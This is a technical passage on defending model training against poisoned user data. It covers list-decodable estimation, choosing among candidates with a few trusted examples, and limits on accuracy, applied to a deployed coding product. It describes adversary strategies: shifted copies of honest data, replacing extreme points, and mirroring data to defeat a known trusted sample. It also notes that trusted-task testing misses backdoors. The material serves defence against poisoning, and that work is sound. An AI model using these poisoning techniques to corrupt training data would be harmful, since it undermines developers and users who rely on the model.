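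A trainer can still use list-decodable estimation, in which an algorithm returns a short list of candidate answers instead of one and guarantees that at least one of them is close to the truth. Balcan and colleagues introduced the idea in 2008, and *Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) gave the first efficient algorithm for high-dimensional means.

The list needs about 1/(1 − ε) entries. If 80,000 of 100,000 examples are poisoned, the adversary can make the poison four shifted copies of the 20,000 honest examples. The data then contain five equally credible populations, and a list that leaves one out might leave out the honest one. About five entries are also enough. A candidate is credible only if about 20,000 examples could have come from a population centred on it, and hardly any example could have come from two populations whose centres are far apart.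 The 100,000 examples can therefore support only about five credible candidates that are far apart.

With the method of Charikar and colleagues, the trainer can lower the bound on the error by accepting a longer list of candidate estimates. At 80% contamination, their theorem allows a list of five, and a list of ten lowers the bound by about 40%. Under bounded covariance, the error of the best candidate is of order σ/√(1 − ε), ignoring a logarithmic factor. At 80% contamination, σ/√(1 − ε) is about 2.2σ.

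Much greater accuracy takes a much longer list. Chen, Compton and colleagues (2025), in *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation*, prove that for Gaussian data with variance 1, an error of at most δ requires a list whose length is of order

exp( log²(1/(1 − ε)) / δ² )

up to a constant in the exponent. With that constant set to 1, a contamination rate of 80% requires about 13 entries for an error of 1, about 32,000 for an error of 0.5, and about 10¹¹² for an error of 0.1. None of these numbers depends on the dimension. But the algorithm that Chen and colleagues describe needs a sample that grows exponentially with the length of the list, so it is only of theoretical interest for errors much below 1.

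### Choosing with a few trusted examples

A company that has to deploy one model needs a way to choose from the list. Charikar and colleagues show that a small sample of verified honest data can identify the right entry, an approach they call semi-verified learning. Choosing from m candidates takes on the order of log m trusted examples, so a list of 100 candidates requires only about three times as many as a list of five.

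A few trusted examples are enough because the trainer only has to compare candidates along the lines that join them. In 10,000 dimensions, an honest example lies about 100σ from the mean, so a handful of examples gives a poor estimate of the mean. Along any one line, however, honest examples vary by only about σ. Suppose the five candidates are 20σ apart and the right one is within 2.2σ of the true mean. A trusted example would have to stray at least 7.8σ from the true mean along one of the four lines from the right candidate to the others to be closer to a wrong candidate. By Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a variable can be far from its mean, the chance of this is at most 1.6% per line, or 6.6% in total. Averaging ten trusted examples reduces the total bound to 0.7%. Hopkins and colleagues also note that a single clean sample can be enough.

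Zhao and Wan (2023), in *High Dimensional Distributed Gradient Descent with Arbitrary Number of Byzantine Attackers*, skip the list. Their algorithm filters the untrusted data until only a few directions still have a large variance. In those directions, it uses the average of the trusted examples, and in all the others the average of the remaining untrusted data. It works with even one trusted example and doesn't require a precise value for ε. The table shows how the error grows, ignoring constants:

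| Contamination rate | Candidates in a list | Error if the adversary only adds points | Error if the adversary replaces points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 1.4σ | 2σ |
| 80% | 5 | 2.2σ | 5σ |
| 90% | 10 | 3.2σ | 10σ |
| 99% | 100 | 10σ | 100σ |

An adversary who replaces points can choose which honest examples survive, so the remaining 20% can be the most extreme ones, with up to five times the normal variance. Poisoned points can then lie further out without being detected. Zhao and Wan prove that no method can improve on these errors by more than a constant factor when the trusted sample is small and the number of dimensions is large.

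At 80% contamination with 50 trusted examples, the error bound for an adversary who only adds points is about 35σ. The trusted examples alone give an error of σ√(d/50), so the bound improves on them only when d exceeds about 60,000. The method did better in experiments than the bound suggests. With 350 of 500 machines hostile and 50 trusted examples, it learned a linear regression with up to 200 weights, while earlier methods that also used trusted data failed from 100 weights upwards. It also did best on a small network for handwritten digits. However, the hostile machines in the regression test sent random noise, which is much less harmful than a consistent push in one direction.

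Guarantees that rely on trusted examples require that the adversary not know those examples. Zhao and Wan describe an attack in which the adversary reflects half of the honest data through the average of the trusted sample. The untrusted data then form two mirror-image groups equally far from that average, so the trusted sample cannot be used to tell which group is genuine.

### What a trusted sample could do for a deployed model

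For a product like Cursor, a trusted sample could consist of sessions by the company's own engineers or by paid testers whose identity it has checked. The sessions would have to use the current version of the model, so at 50 sessions per five-hour round, the company would need about 87,500 a year. Reusing a small, fixed set would be cheaper, but an adversary who watched many successive versions might work out what it contains.

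The theorems also assume that trusted examples come from the same distribution as honest users' data, but engineers at an AI company probably write different code from most customers. This mismatch matters less for choosing between candidates than for estimating a mean directly. If the candidates are 20σ apart, a difference of 5σ between engineers and customers would seldom change the choice, but in Zhao and Wan's method it could shift the estimate by the full 5σ.

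Many products have sources that are neither fully trusted nor fully untrusted, such as customers who have paid for years and accounts opened yesterday. *Robust Estimation Under Heterogeneous Corruption Rates* (2025) studies data whose points have different known contamination rates. It treats a small trusted sample plus a mostly poisoned dataset as a special case. The difficulty is deciding how much weight to give the points with higher contamination rates.

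When most of the data are poisoned, a trusted sample makes the error finite again, but the error may still be too large. User feedback is so noisy that the average honest gradient may be much shorter than σ, so an error of 2.2σ could reverse the direction of an update. Grouping interactions by account can lower the error bound. If every account supplies 100 interactions and the company has 100 trusted ones, Zhao and Wan's bound falls to about 0.45σ at 80% contamination, ignoring constants and assuming that honest accounts are alike. For classifiers, the guarantee can be uninformative. Charikar and colleagues point out that their bound on a linear classifier's loss is of order 1/√(1 − ε), while a classifier with all weights at zero already has a loss of only 0.69.

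Trusted examples are more useful for testing a finished model, because the test's accuracy does not depend on ε, σ or the number of weights. By running a new version on 10,000 trusted tasks not used in training, a company can measure the model's success rate to within about one percentage point, however it was trained. The contaminated data could not provide this guarantee. However, the guarantee covers only average performance on tasks like those in the sample, so the test would miss a backdoor whose trigger appears in none of them.
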